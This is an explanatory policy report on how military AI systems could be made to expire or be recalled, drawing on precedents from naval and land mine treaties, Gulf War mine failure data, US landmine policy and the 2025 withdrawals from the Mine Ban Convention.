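# Sunset clauses and recall mechanisms for military AI systems

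## What it means for a military AI system to expire or be recalled

A sunset clause ends a law, a permission or a restriction on a set date unless someone renews it. A recall is an order to take systems already in the field out of service. Both are common in civilian life. Military AI ranges from missiles that pick out their own targets to chatbots that draft a staff officer's emails. A sunset clause would end such a system's service on a date fixed in advance, while a recall would let a government end it later, when something has gone wrong. It is less clear whether anyone could enforce either, and that depends on some distinctions that people tend to blur in ordinary speech.

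### The basic terms

A sunset clause ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. For example, a town council might let a café put tables on the pavement until 31 October and require a new vote before the tables can come back. The permission ends even if nobody has complained about the café. The default on lapse is what happens if the date arrives and nobody acts, which in this case is that the tables go. A magazine subscription that renews itself also has an end date, but it has the opposite default, so the magazines keep coming if the subscriber does nothing.

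A recall starts with a decision, such as a carmaker's order to bring in every car of a model whose airbags can rupture. Giving the order may take an afternoon, but garages may need years to work through the cars, so the practical work has a separate name here, removal. Deactivation is narrower and means only switching something off. A bank deactivates a lost card by blocking it, even though someone may still have the card.

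Decommissioning is the planned, permanent end of a system's service, including what happens to its software and data. When an office retires a laptop, for example, someone saves the files worth keeping, wipes the disk and removes the machine from the inventory. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), two researchers at the UN's disarmament research institute, write in the policy note *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that armed forces tend to neglect this stage. They want governments to record a system's performance throughout its life, as evidence for deciding when to retire it. They also warn against selling or donating obsolete AI to less advanced militaries, because it may fail there or an adversary may capture it and take it apart.

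### Permission, function and copies

Three separate things can end: the legal permission to use a system, the working of the system, and the existence of copies of it.

Suppose an army authorises a target-recognition model for its reconnaissance drones for two years, up to 30 June. Technicians load the model onto 400 drones, the contractor keeps the original on its own servers, and two depots hold backups. Nobody renews the authorisation, so from 1 July a commander who flies with the model running is breaking the rules. But the software has no connection to the ministry's files, so it still starts up and marks vehicles as well as it did in June. The army then sends technicians to disable the model on every drone, and the system stops working. The contractor's original and the depots' backups still exist, though, and anyone with one of those copies and a suitable drone could quickly get the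 system running again.

A system's permission, operation and copies can also end in a different sequence. A self-disarming mine stops working when its battery runs down, whatever its legal status, whereas the Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began with an order in 2026. Permission can be ended with a signature or an expiry date, but disabling a system requires access to it, and eliminating its copies requires knowing where they all are.

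Some time limits apply only to a single use of a system, whereas a sunset clause would end the authorisation to use it. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest that rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a military may use force, could let an autonomous system act only for a set period before a human must check in. When that period runs out, the mission pauses, but the army may still own the system and send it out again the next day.

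### Which systems

A recall order has to specify which systems it covers, and "AI" is too broad a term for that. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) surveys military uses of AI and concludes that people should avoid the term wherever they can, because the faults of one type of system often do not apply to another. Three types matter most here.

Once activated, autonomous weapon systems select and engage targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a drone that seeks out radars, dates from the late 1980s. Newer systems rely on learned image recognition. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this amounts to less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed, and doubt that it is enough. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module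 that guides a drone over the last stretch to its target if jamming has cut the link to the operator. This complicates recall planning, because the drone can also complete its attack when an order to stop fails to reach it.

Decision-support systems advise people, for example on targets, but do not apply force themselves. The Israeli system Lavender scores individuals on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, then ranks them for possible attack. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. In the United States the main example is the Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing military data. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it has more than 100,000 users in the armed forces and the Pentagon. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*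 (Croxton, 2026) cites the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Unless the Pentagon has kept those systems working, a recall of Maven would leave its users with no earlier system to return to.

The last type is the general language model, which writes and summarises text on request. Military staffs use it much as office workers do. The Pentagon launched its platform for such models, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and announced at the end of August 2026 that it was adding OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the platform then had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. It also cites an unnamed person "familiar with uses at OpenAI", who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists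 of routine paperwork in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. Three weeks later, Graham (2026) reported that *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

These types overlap. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that the same munition may attack on a human's authorisation in one mission and on its own in another, and that advisory software can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. Some decision-support systems also contain language models, which draft briefings or answer analysts' questions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore propose a test based on behaviour. A system needs extra oversight if it cannot function without machine learning, with the risks that brings, and if the learned part contributes, with some autonomy, to decisions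 about lethal force. By that test Lavender would qualify and a chatbot that drafts supply contracts would not, even if the same language model also served a targeting cell. A recall that named only the targeting tool would leave the model in use in the chatbot.

### Training and weights

In a system built on hand-written rules, a programmer spells out the behaviour: if a radar signal has this frequency and this pulse pattern, steer towards it. A learning system gets its behaviour from data. Engineers start with a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. They feed it an example, say a picture that a person has labelled "tank", and compare the function's answer with the label. They then calculate which small change to each weight would shrink the error, make those changes, and go on to the next example. In symbols, the system computes

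y = f(x, w)

where x is the input, y the output and w the full set of weights. Training is the search for values of w that keep the error low across the examples.

A trained model's weights are stored as a file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and a copy performs exactly as well as the original. An army can count 400 recalled drones back into the armoury just as it would count rifles, but it can't tell from the count whether anyone copied the file while the drones were out.

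Engineers can freeze the weights once training is over. The model then remains the same function for as long as it is in use, and behaves differently only if someone installs a new version. Other models go on learning in use, so that after each batch of experience

w(new) = w(old) + Δ

where Δ depends on what the system has just encountered. Tests carried out before fielding describe the old weights. After some months in use the thing the authority approved may no longer exist in the form it approved, and 400 drones that each learn separately amount to 400 different models. Persi Paoli and Afina raise a related problem: a learning system may keep biases or strategic patterns from its first deployment, which is why they recommend retraining and fresh checks before an army sells it or gives it a new task.

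A model's performance can decline even if its weights are frozen, because its surroundings change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several such failures, including a targeting model trained in forest that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They also warn of drift, a decline in performance after fielding that operators may not be able to detect. This is probably the best technical argument for putting an end date on an authorisation, because test results become outdated and an end date means someone has to test again. But the results may become outdated before that date. If an authorisation ends on 30 June and an enemy changes the look of his vehicles in February, the test results are worthless for the last four months. The military can recall the model before the end date, but only if someone notices the change.

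### The legal wording in the EU's AI Act

The clearest legal definition of a recall for AI comes from a law that does not apply to armed forces. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems largely as products, and its definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of that article. A recall is any measure that aims at the system's "return to the provider", at "taking out of service" or at "disabling the use" of a system already available to deployers, meaning the organisations that use it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. So a recall reaches systems in users' hands, and a withdrawal stops the ones that have not got there yet. (In arms control, withdrawal means a state's departure from a treaty, and from here on the word has only that sense.)

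The Act defines a recall by its aim, so a recall that fails still counts as one. None of the three alternatives in the definition requires anyone to destroy copies. A user who returns a file, unlike a driver who returns a car, still has it unless they also delete their copy. A recall under the Act can therefore stop a system from working while leaving every copy in existence.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed the definition of a "safety component" in *Article 3* but kept the wording of these two the same.

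The military exclusion also survived the amendment. Under *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems insofar as a public or private body markets, fields or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Recital 24* explains that national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the context of lethal force.

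The plain-language summary in the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes. Under the law itself, the exemption depends on how a system is marketed and used. The difference matters greatly for general language models, since hardly anyone designs them only for war. Under *Recital 24*, the Act covers a system that a company markets for both military and civilian purposes, as well as a military system that someone uses for police or humanitarian work. It does not cover a civilian system in military use. If a company sells one model to an insurer and to a defence ministry, a recall under the Act could therefore take the model away from the insurer while the ministry kept running the same weights.

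### Five questions for every case

Armed forces therefore need expiry and recall rules from treaties, national directives, contracts, or the weapon's engineering. The same five questions apply to each of the eight cases below.

1. What triggers the end? It may be a date, a physical process such as a draining battery, a failed test, or an order. An order needs a person who is willing to give it.
2. What is the default on lapse? If nobody acts when the date arrives, the system either stops or carries on, and the answer settles which side has to do the persuading.
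3. Who has the access needed to carry it out? The official with the legal power to end a system's service may not be the one who holds the hardware, the passwords or the file.
4. How can others check that it happened? The others may be a parliament, an ally, a treaty partner or an enemy. Secrecy makes this harder: Wood and colleagues had to fall back on educated guesses for some of the systems in their survey.
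5. What does ignoring it cost? The price might be a lost contract, a court case, a rival's retaliation, or nothing at all.

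## Mines that must disarm themselves

Governments have been writing rules that make weapons expire since at least 1907, starting with mines. A mine works much like a very simple autonomous weapon. Someone lays it and leaves, and it explodes when a ship, vehicle or person sets it off. Most mines have no radio link for a recall order, so the maker has to build in whatever will end their working life.

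### The Hague rules of 1907

In October 1907 a peace conference at The Hague adopted Convention VIII, on automatic contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them. The delegates conceded in the preamble that they could not forbid these mines, and settled for restricting them. Article I, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, contains three rules:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
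- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its moorings.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its mark.

The one-hour limit requires a timer. Anchored mines must instead disarm when they break loose, so a designer can use the pull of the cable to hold the firing switch closed. If the cable breaks, the switch opens. But an anchored mine that stayed on its cable could remain live for the whole war. Governments promised only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time, and to remove their own mines after the war.

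Some navies did not yet own mines that could do any of this. Article VI required them to convert their stocks "as soon as possible" but set no deadline.

The convention also had its own term of seven years from its entry into force, which the treaty record *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) dates to 26 January 1910. The term ended in January 1917, but the convention continued for every government that had not denounced it in writing. This is the opposite of a sunset clause, because the rules continued by default. The parties had also promised to reopen the subject six months before the term ended, but by then, in July 1916, the First World War was under way, and the third peace conference at which they had hoped to settle the matter never met.

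By then the convention did not formally apply to the war anyway. Under Article VII it applied only if every belligerent was a party, so one non-party freed all the others from its rules. Bulgaria, which entered the war in 1915, had signed but never ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*. A legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has "never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907", including both world wars. It did influence customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do, but a navy that laid unconverted mines in 1914 broke no treaty rule.

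### Thirty days and 120 days

The rules for land mines are much more exact. They date from 1996, when governments amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The amended text, the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), is strictest about anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. The army that uses these mines knows only roughly where they lie.

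The Protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits for scattered anti-personnel mines. At most 10% of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together may leave at most one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days. For a field of 10,000 mines:

10,000 × 10% = 1,000 mines, at most, left unexploded after 30 days

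10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 mines, at most, still working after 120 days

If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 990 of the 1,000 mines that remain. In general,

p × q ≤ 0.001

where p is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and q is the share of those failures in which the back-up fails too. With p at 10%, q can be no more than 1%. A manufacturer that got p down to 1% could get by with a back-up that failed one time in ten. But q is a failure rate among mines that are already faulty, and it may be much worse than the back-up's rate across the whole batch, for instance if the same bad solder joint disables both mechanisms.

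The limits also apply to mines that soldiers lay by hand, with one exception. An army may use long-lived anti-personnel mines inside a marked area if it fences and monitors the area to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before it leaves. The rule is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". An anti-handling device is a trap that fires when someone tampers with the mine, and the Protocol forbids any that can still work after a self-deactivating mine has stopped working.

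On joining the Protocol, a state could declare that it would defer the self-destruction and self-deactivation rules for up to nine years after the Protocol took effect, but only for mines made before then. United Nations treaty records list 107 parties and give the effective date as 3 December 1998, so the last deferrals ran out in December 2007. The Dutch Treaty Database lists such a declaration by Belarus in March 2004. In the meantime, a deferring state had to minimise its use of the old mines, and any scattered ones needed at least one of the two mechanisms. The 1907 convention had set no deadline for converting old mines.

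But enforcement is weak. The percentages are requirements for how manufacturers design and build mines, and the Protocol provides no inspectors to test whether they are met. The parties meet every year, file reports and consult each other about disputes. They must also provide for criminal penalties against people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of the rules. A government that buys a batch of bad timers risks little more than being questioned by other parties at the annual conference.

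### Why a flat battery is the safer default

Self-destruction requires a clock to keep time, a circuit to pass on the signal and a detonator to fire, and if any one of these fails, the mine may stay live. Self-deactivation is passive, so it does not require any mechanism to work at a set time. The Protocol defines it as the "irreversible exhaustion" of a component that the munition needs to work, such as a battery. A mine with an electric fuse needs current to detect a target and to fire, so it stops working when the battery runs out.

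Faults in an active mechanism, such as a timed charge, tend to leave the mine live, while many faults in a passive one, such as a battery that runs down, only disable it sooner than planned. If the battery goes flat too early, the timed charge will not fire, but the mine will not work either.

The Protocol requires both mechanisms because passive shutdown is slow and imprecise, and because a mine with a flat battery still contains its explosive. Soldiers set most American self-destructing mines to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, but the batteries take 90 to 120 days to run down. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office on mines in the 1991 Gulf War, cites bomb-disposal workers who believed they had seen American mines explode in Kuwait more than a year after the war, with no apparent trigger. The batteries should have been dead for many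 months by then, and the workers suspected that the desert heat had set off the mines.

The timed charge gets rid of the explosive, but the blast endangers anyone nearby. American scatterable mines blow up between 80% and 100% of the way through their set time, so a four-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. US disposal teams normally wait 22 days before they approach leftover Gators, which are air-dropped mines. That is the longest setting, 15 days, plus a safety margin of about 50%.

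### Failure rates on paper and in Kuwait

GAO collected several official figures for how often the self-destruct mechanism fails, and they differ by a factor of hundreds.

| Evidence in the GAO report | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department's stated reliability | Mines that fail to self-destruct | 0.01% |
| Proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years | Live mines left after the tests | None |
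| Army field manual, 1998 | Mines that fail to self-destruct as intended | 2–5% |
| Army study, July 2000, of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine | Duds | Over 7% with short-duration fuses, over 10% with long |
| Test of 564 mines from the Volcano dispenser | Failures of any kind | 66 mines, or 11.7% |

The figures differ partly because they cover different kinds of failure. The Volcano failures included 24 mines that had never armed and several that blew up too early, but just one dud that could still explode. A soldier relying on the mines would count all of these as failures, but the dud matters most to a farmer who later walks across the field.

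The largest body of field evidence comes from the Gulf War. US forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines, nearly all of them Gators. At the department's stated failure rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. Kuwait then hired Conventional Munitions Systems to clear one of the battlefield's seven sectors, and the company reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not self-destructed.

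That is about 1.7% of all the mines used in the war, from a single sector. The Department of Defense accused GAO of "assertions and speculations" and called the contractor's data unreliable. It had some grounds for this, since the company counted 746 anti-tank mines of the artillery-fired type, although US forces had reported firing only 432. But even without the artillery mines, the data show 1,046 duds among the 116,770 Gators dropped, a failure rate of 0.9%, or some 90 times the official one. The department offered no alternative count. Its own project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged the techniques and record-keeping thorough, and the department later used the same data to estimate what safer fuses would cost.

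The 2–5% failure rate in the Army's field manual fits the Kuwaiti count far better than the department's claim. It would have left about 2,350 to 5,900 unexploded mines across the whole theatre. The proving-ground result may well be accurate for test conditions, but in the Gulf, wind buried mines that had landed on the surface. The mechanism also becomes less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard ground, according to Army manuals.

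None of this shows that the mines would have broken the 1996 Protocol, had it existed. Their 1.7% failure rate is well below the 10% allowed at 30 days. The limit of one in 1,000 at 120 days would have allowed about 118 working mines from the whole war. Clearance teams treated all 1,977 mines as hazardous, but nobody reported how many still had a live battery.

A timer also helps people only if they know when it started. GAO quotes an Army report that the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without recording or reporting them, and that American ground units later found themselves manoeuvring through the minefields. Service records attribute no US casualties to American mines, but list 142 casualties from mines or other munitions of unknown or misidentified type. The Protocol now requires armies to record the area, number, laying time and self-destruct period of scattered mines.

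### American policy since 2004

US policy distinguishes "persistent" mines, which lack self-destruct and self-deactivation features, from "non-persistent" ones, which have both. In 2004 the Bush administration announced that American forces would use persistent anti-personnel mines only in Korea, and would stop using them there after 2010. They could still use non-persistent mines worldwide.

Later presidents disagreed mostly about self-destructing mines. In 2014 the Obama administration stopped acquiring anti-personnel mines, with or without timers, and gave up using them outside the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration reversed this in January 2020 and let regional commanders use non-persistent mines anywhere, as the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* describes. Officials defended the decision by putting the chance that an anti-personnel mine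 stays active past its set period at six in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020). This figure seems to describe both mechanisms working together, so it is not directly comparable with the Kuwaiti count, which covers mines that had failed to self-destruct.

In June 2022, President Biden again limited U.S. use of anti-personnel mines to Korea, having called the 2020 decision "reckless" during his campaign, according to AP's *Most land mine use by U.S. military banned except for Korea*. But in November 2024 he approved a transfer of non-persistent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

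In the latest documented change, a memo of 2 December 2025 from Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War (2025), again removes the geographic limits and returns the decision to regional commanders, who must inform the secretary after authorising the mines. The attached interim policy keeps the ban on persistent mines. It goes further than the Protocol in one respect, by requiring every mine, including anti-tank mines and those laid by hand, to be built to self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up. The services must also keep testing the stockpile, particularly the self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

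Hegseth ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. The interim policy stays in force until he signs a new one, even if officials miss the deadline. *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the Quaker lobby group FCNL, still describes the December memo as current policy.

In late March 2026, photographs appeared of anti-tank mines scattered in a residential area near Shiraz, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts had identified them as part of the American Gator system, and that this appeared to be the first US use of such weapons in more than two decades. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether US forces had dropped the mines, whether they had warned civilians, and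 what current US policy was. The Gator system normally scatters anti-personnel mines as well as anti-tank mines. If the photographs show only anti-tank mines, the Protocol's percentages do not apply to them, but the interim policy's 30-day rule does.

### Whether a timer makes a mine acceptable

The military case for mines is that they help an outnumbered force. Hegseth argues in the memo that they protect defenders from being outflanked and steer attackers into places where other weapons can hit them, using fewer soldiers and munitions. Officials gave a similar reason for the transfer to Ukraine. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) quotes Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, as saying that the Ukrainians needed things that could "help slow down" the Russian advance. On this view, the real humanitarian problem is mines that kill children thirty years after a war, which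 a mine that becomes inactive within four months cannot do.

Timers also have a purely military advantage. An army that scatters mines in front of an enemy may want to drive through the same ground a week later. In the Gulf War, some American commanders were reluctant to use mines because they feared for their own troops, and after-action reports included requests for mines that soldiers could switch on and off. The interim policy allows the services to buy such systems. This military advantage probably helps explain why the ban on persistent mines has survived every change of president since 2004.

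The evidence that scattered mines achieve much is weaker than the memo suggests. GAO asked for records of the mines' effect in the Gulf War and received nothing showing that they had killed enemy soldiers, destroyed equipment or restricted enemy movement. But GAO did not set out to judge the usefulness of mines, and many of the records were missing. The war was also a poor test of a defensive weapon, because the American side was mostly attacking.

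Humanitarian groups object first that a mine set to disarm itself after 15 days can kill a farmer as well as a soldier until then. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production. The figure is not limited to mines with timers, so it does not settle the argument about them.

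They also object to the mines that remain after the timer runs out. When the United States announced the transfer to Ukraine, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said self-deactivation was "not enough" because deminers must approach any explosive object as if it might go off (The Moscow Times, *US Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy*, 2024). Under the Protocol, up to 1,000 mines in the field of 10,000 may lie unexploded after 30 days, and no more than ten should still work after 120 days. If all 1,000 are still there, at least 990 should be dead, but deminers cannot tell which by looking. They have to treat every one as live, and the land stays closed until someone has cleared it.

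The two sides are partly answering different questions. A timer that works as designed greatly reduces the number of people a minefield can kill in the decades after a war, and opponents have not shown otherwise. It reduces the cost of clearance much less, and it does not protect someone who walks into the field before the timer runs out. The states that joined the Mine Ban Convention gave up all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers.

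### From batteries to software

Software can copy the passive design by using an expiring licence, a signed digital permission that a device must renew regularly to keep working. Like the battery, the licence runs out, so the device stops if the link fails or the issuing office forgets to renew it. The current draft of international rules on autonomous weapons also contains wording on self-destruction. The standard for mines is a useful model as well, with a stated failure rate, a date by which to measure it, and a back-up that does not share the main mechanism's weaknesses. The Kuwaiti count is a reason to measure the failure rate in the field.

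If 10,000 mines each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of outliving their limit, about ten will, and a much higher number is very unlikely. If 10,000 drones run the same program, one flaw in the expiry check affects all of them. If the chance of such a flaw is also one in 1,000, the average number of survivors is still ten, but the actual number is either none or 10,000. Mines can share faults too, and the Army once suspended a whole production lot of an artillery-fired mine after the lot failed a test. But a lot is only part of the stockpile, whereas a software version may run on the entire fleet.

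Software also does not wear out. The Protocol requires the exhaustion of a component, such as the battery, to be irreversible, and for a sealed mine in a field it practically is. But people recharge a drone's battery after every flight. A clock in software can be set back, and a technician with enough access can remove the licence check. A learned model's weights may also remain on a server long after every drone that carried them has stopped working, whereas a mine that has destroyed itself leaves no copy.

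The largest difference between mines and drones may be who is near the weapon when it expires. An army has usually moved on by the time its mines expire, and may be glad that they no longer work. It keeps its drones in its own depots, with its own technicians, and in the middle of a war it could have strong reasons to keep flying them past their expiry date.

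## Removing a whole class of weapon under the Mine Ban Convention

The Mine Ban Convention relies on governments to give up their anti-personnel mines, whereas a timer disarms a mine whether or not its owner still wants it to work. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer these mines, even those with timers, and they must destroy the ones they already have. In effect, the convention is a recall order that governments issue to their own armed forces. It is also called the Ottawa Convention, because 122 governments signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. It took effect on 1 March 1999, has no end date and allows no reservations, so a state cannot join and keep an exception for itself.

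### Deadlines, reports and training mines

In the convention text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, Article 4 gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile, and Article 5 gives it ten years to clear the mined areas under its control. Both periods start when the convention takes effect for that state, and both are maximums, since the state must finish "as soon as possible". A state that cannot clear its minefields in time may ask the other members for up to ten more years, and may ask again when those run out. The convention allows no extension for stockpiles. An army controls its own depots, but a minefield may lie behind an enemy's front line or be unmapped.

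A state that misses a deadline is in breach, but its mines still work, so the convention relies heavily on reporting. A new member must send the UN a first report within 180 days, and then another by 30 April every year.

Members may keep some mines to train deminers and test detectors, up to "the minimum number absolutely necessary". The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counts 62 states that do so. They declare a total of about 110,000 mines, though some of the declarations date from the 2000s. Finland had the most. It began with 16,500 and still had 15,509 at the end of 2024, after using up 82 that year. At that rate, the remaining mines would have lasted another 189 years. The campaign warns that mines left unused for years may in effect be a stockpile.

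### The record on destruction and clearance

By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed their whole stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. Another 67 had confirmed that they never held any, except in some cases for training. Only two members had missed the four-year deadline and still had mines to destroy.

Greece was required to destroy its stockpiled mines by March 2008, but 261,347 of the 1.57 million it declared were left at the end of 2024. It sends them to a Croatian company for destruction, and the work stopped at the start of 2025 while the company improved its plant.

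Ukraine had until June 2010 to destroy its stockpile of antipersonnel mines. It has destroyed 3.4 million and has reported the same remainder, 3,364,433, every year since 2020. Of these, 605 were in Crimea when Russia seized it in 2014. The Ukrainian government says it cannot count the rest until Russian forces leave the country, because some depots may be in occupied territory or may have been attacked. The reported remainder therefore comes from old records, and nobody knows how many of these mines still exist.

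Clearance has gone much worse. In 2014 the members set a goal of clearing every mined area by 2025, but only five states finished in that time. In October 2025, 32 members still had minefields to clear, and 26 of them had been clearing them for 20 years or more. Only two were still within their original ten-year deadlines, and some of the others had requested as many as six extensions. Croatia declared its clearance complete in March 2026, bringing the number of states that have cleared all their known minefields to 32, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

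Governments blame delays in clearing mines on lack of money, border disputes, fighting, difficult terrain and extreme weather. Some of these reasons are more convincing than others. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ecuador each have less than five square kilometres left to clear, reported little progress during their latest extensions, and have now asked for a fifth. Burkina Faso, by contrast, had no minefields to clear until improvised mines turned up on its territory. The state that controls the land must clear it, even if somebody else laid the mines.

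In 2024 members took 1,115 square kilometres off their lists of dangerous land, 420 more than in 2023, but surveyors had concluded from information alone that almost 80% of that area held no mines. The area that deminers physically cleared fell by 40%. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a notice from the British clearance charity MAG, reports that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025.

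### Counting with and without inspectors

The convention has no standing inspectorate. Since 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has filled part of the gap with its yearbook, which it describes as neither "a technical verification system" nor "a formal inspection regime". Its researchers collect public information, visit some countries and compare governments' statements from year to year. The campaign opposes mines, but its stockpile figures come mainly from the governments' own reports, so its bias is a smaller risk than a government miscounting or lying.

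Stockpile estimates for countries outside the convention can depend heavily on a government's word. In 1999 the campaign put their combined stockpiles at about 160 million mines, and it now thinks the total may be below 50 million. The campaign once estimated that China alone had 110 million, but in 2014 China told it that the figure was "less than" five million, without making clear how it had counted. This revision alone could account for about 105 million of the fall, even if China destroyed no mines.

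A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and the members can vote to send a fact-finding mission. Thailand requested an explanation from Cambodia in July 2025, after mines injured several Thai soldiers on the border. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, but a British expert who looked at photographs thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. More than a year later, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the campaign's new yearbook still attributed the mine use in that area to unconfirmed actors.

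By contrast, inspectors monitor the destruction of weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Members declare their stocks to the OPCW, an organisation in The Hague, whose inspectors check the declarations and monitor the destruction plants. The deadline was April 2007, with extensions to April 2012 at the latest. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the final date. The American delay was partly because people who lived near the depots objected to incinerators, and Congress had the army develop other methods for the last two sites. Inspection didn't keep either country on schedule, but it gave other members good reason to believe the final total of about 72,000 tonnes destroyed across all members.

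Inspectors can verify the destruction only of weapons they know about. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared some 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW verified their destruction. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on a town in March 2017.

### Five states leave

Under Article 20, a member may leave the Mine Ban Convention if it gives six months' notice and explains its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. No state had left before 2025, when five gave notice within two months of each other.

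| State | Notice given in 2025 | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August | 20 February 2026 |

Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes the withdrawals as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. In a joint statement in March 2025, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers said that military threats to NATO states bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said in April that his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in a more versatile way.

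Military officials in Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently said they could do without the mines. Latvia's armed forces assessed in January 2024 whether to leave the convention and advised against it. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued that mines do little against mechanised infantry, that minefields need watching around the clock, and that far more efficient weapons exist. In December 2024 the Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to leave. The Finnish forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability. Finland carried out a new review before its decision but did not publish the review.

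The public evidence that these countries need anti-personnel mines is therefore thin. But the ministers were asking for the option to use mines, and a weapon that is useless today may be useful in a war that goes badly. Article 20 also gives a state that expects an attack a good reason to leave while it is still at peace, because it bars members from leaving during a war, when they are most tempted to go. The Finnish statement fits this reasoning closely.

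The five states faced no penalty for leaving, though the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and at least 22 members of the convention objected, and more than 80,000 people signed a petition. All five had regularly voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the convention and had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. They no longer had stockpiles, apart from training mines, so they now have to make or buy new mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will produce them.

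### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine was already at war, so a notice of withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended. On 18 July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. The suspension has no fixed end date, but an explanatory note to the Ukrainian bill ties it to the end of the war with Russia and lists criteria for deciding when the war has ended.

Ukraine's legal case rests on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave or suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine says it joined the mine ban in reliance on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States undertook not to use force against it. It argues that Russia's invasion removed that basis. Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry also objects on military grounds, saying that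 Russia's mass use of these mines gives "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines rejects Ukraine's argument. The ban applies "under any circumstances", including war, and Ukraine knew this when it joined. The convention was written for situations such as an invasion, so an invasion can hardly count as an unforeseen change. The campaign's claim that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument in wartime is less convincing. That article provides only that the Vienna rules do not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves the question open. Ukraine still has the weaker case overall, because Article 20 would have no purpose if a state that could not leave during a war could use the war as grounds to suspend its membership.

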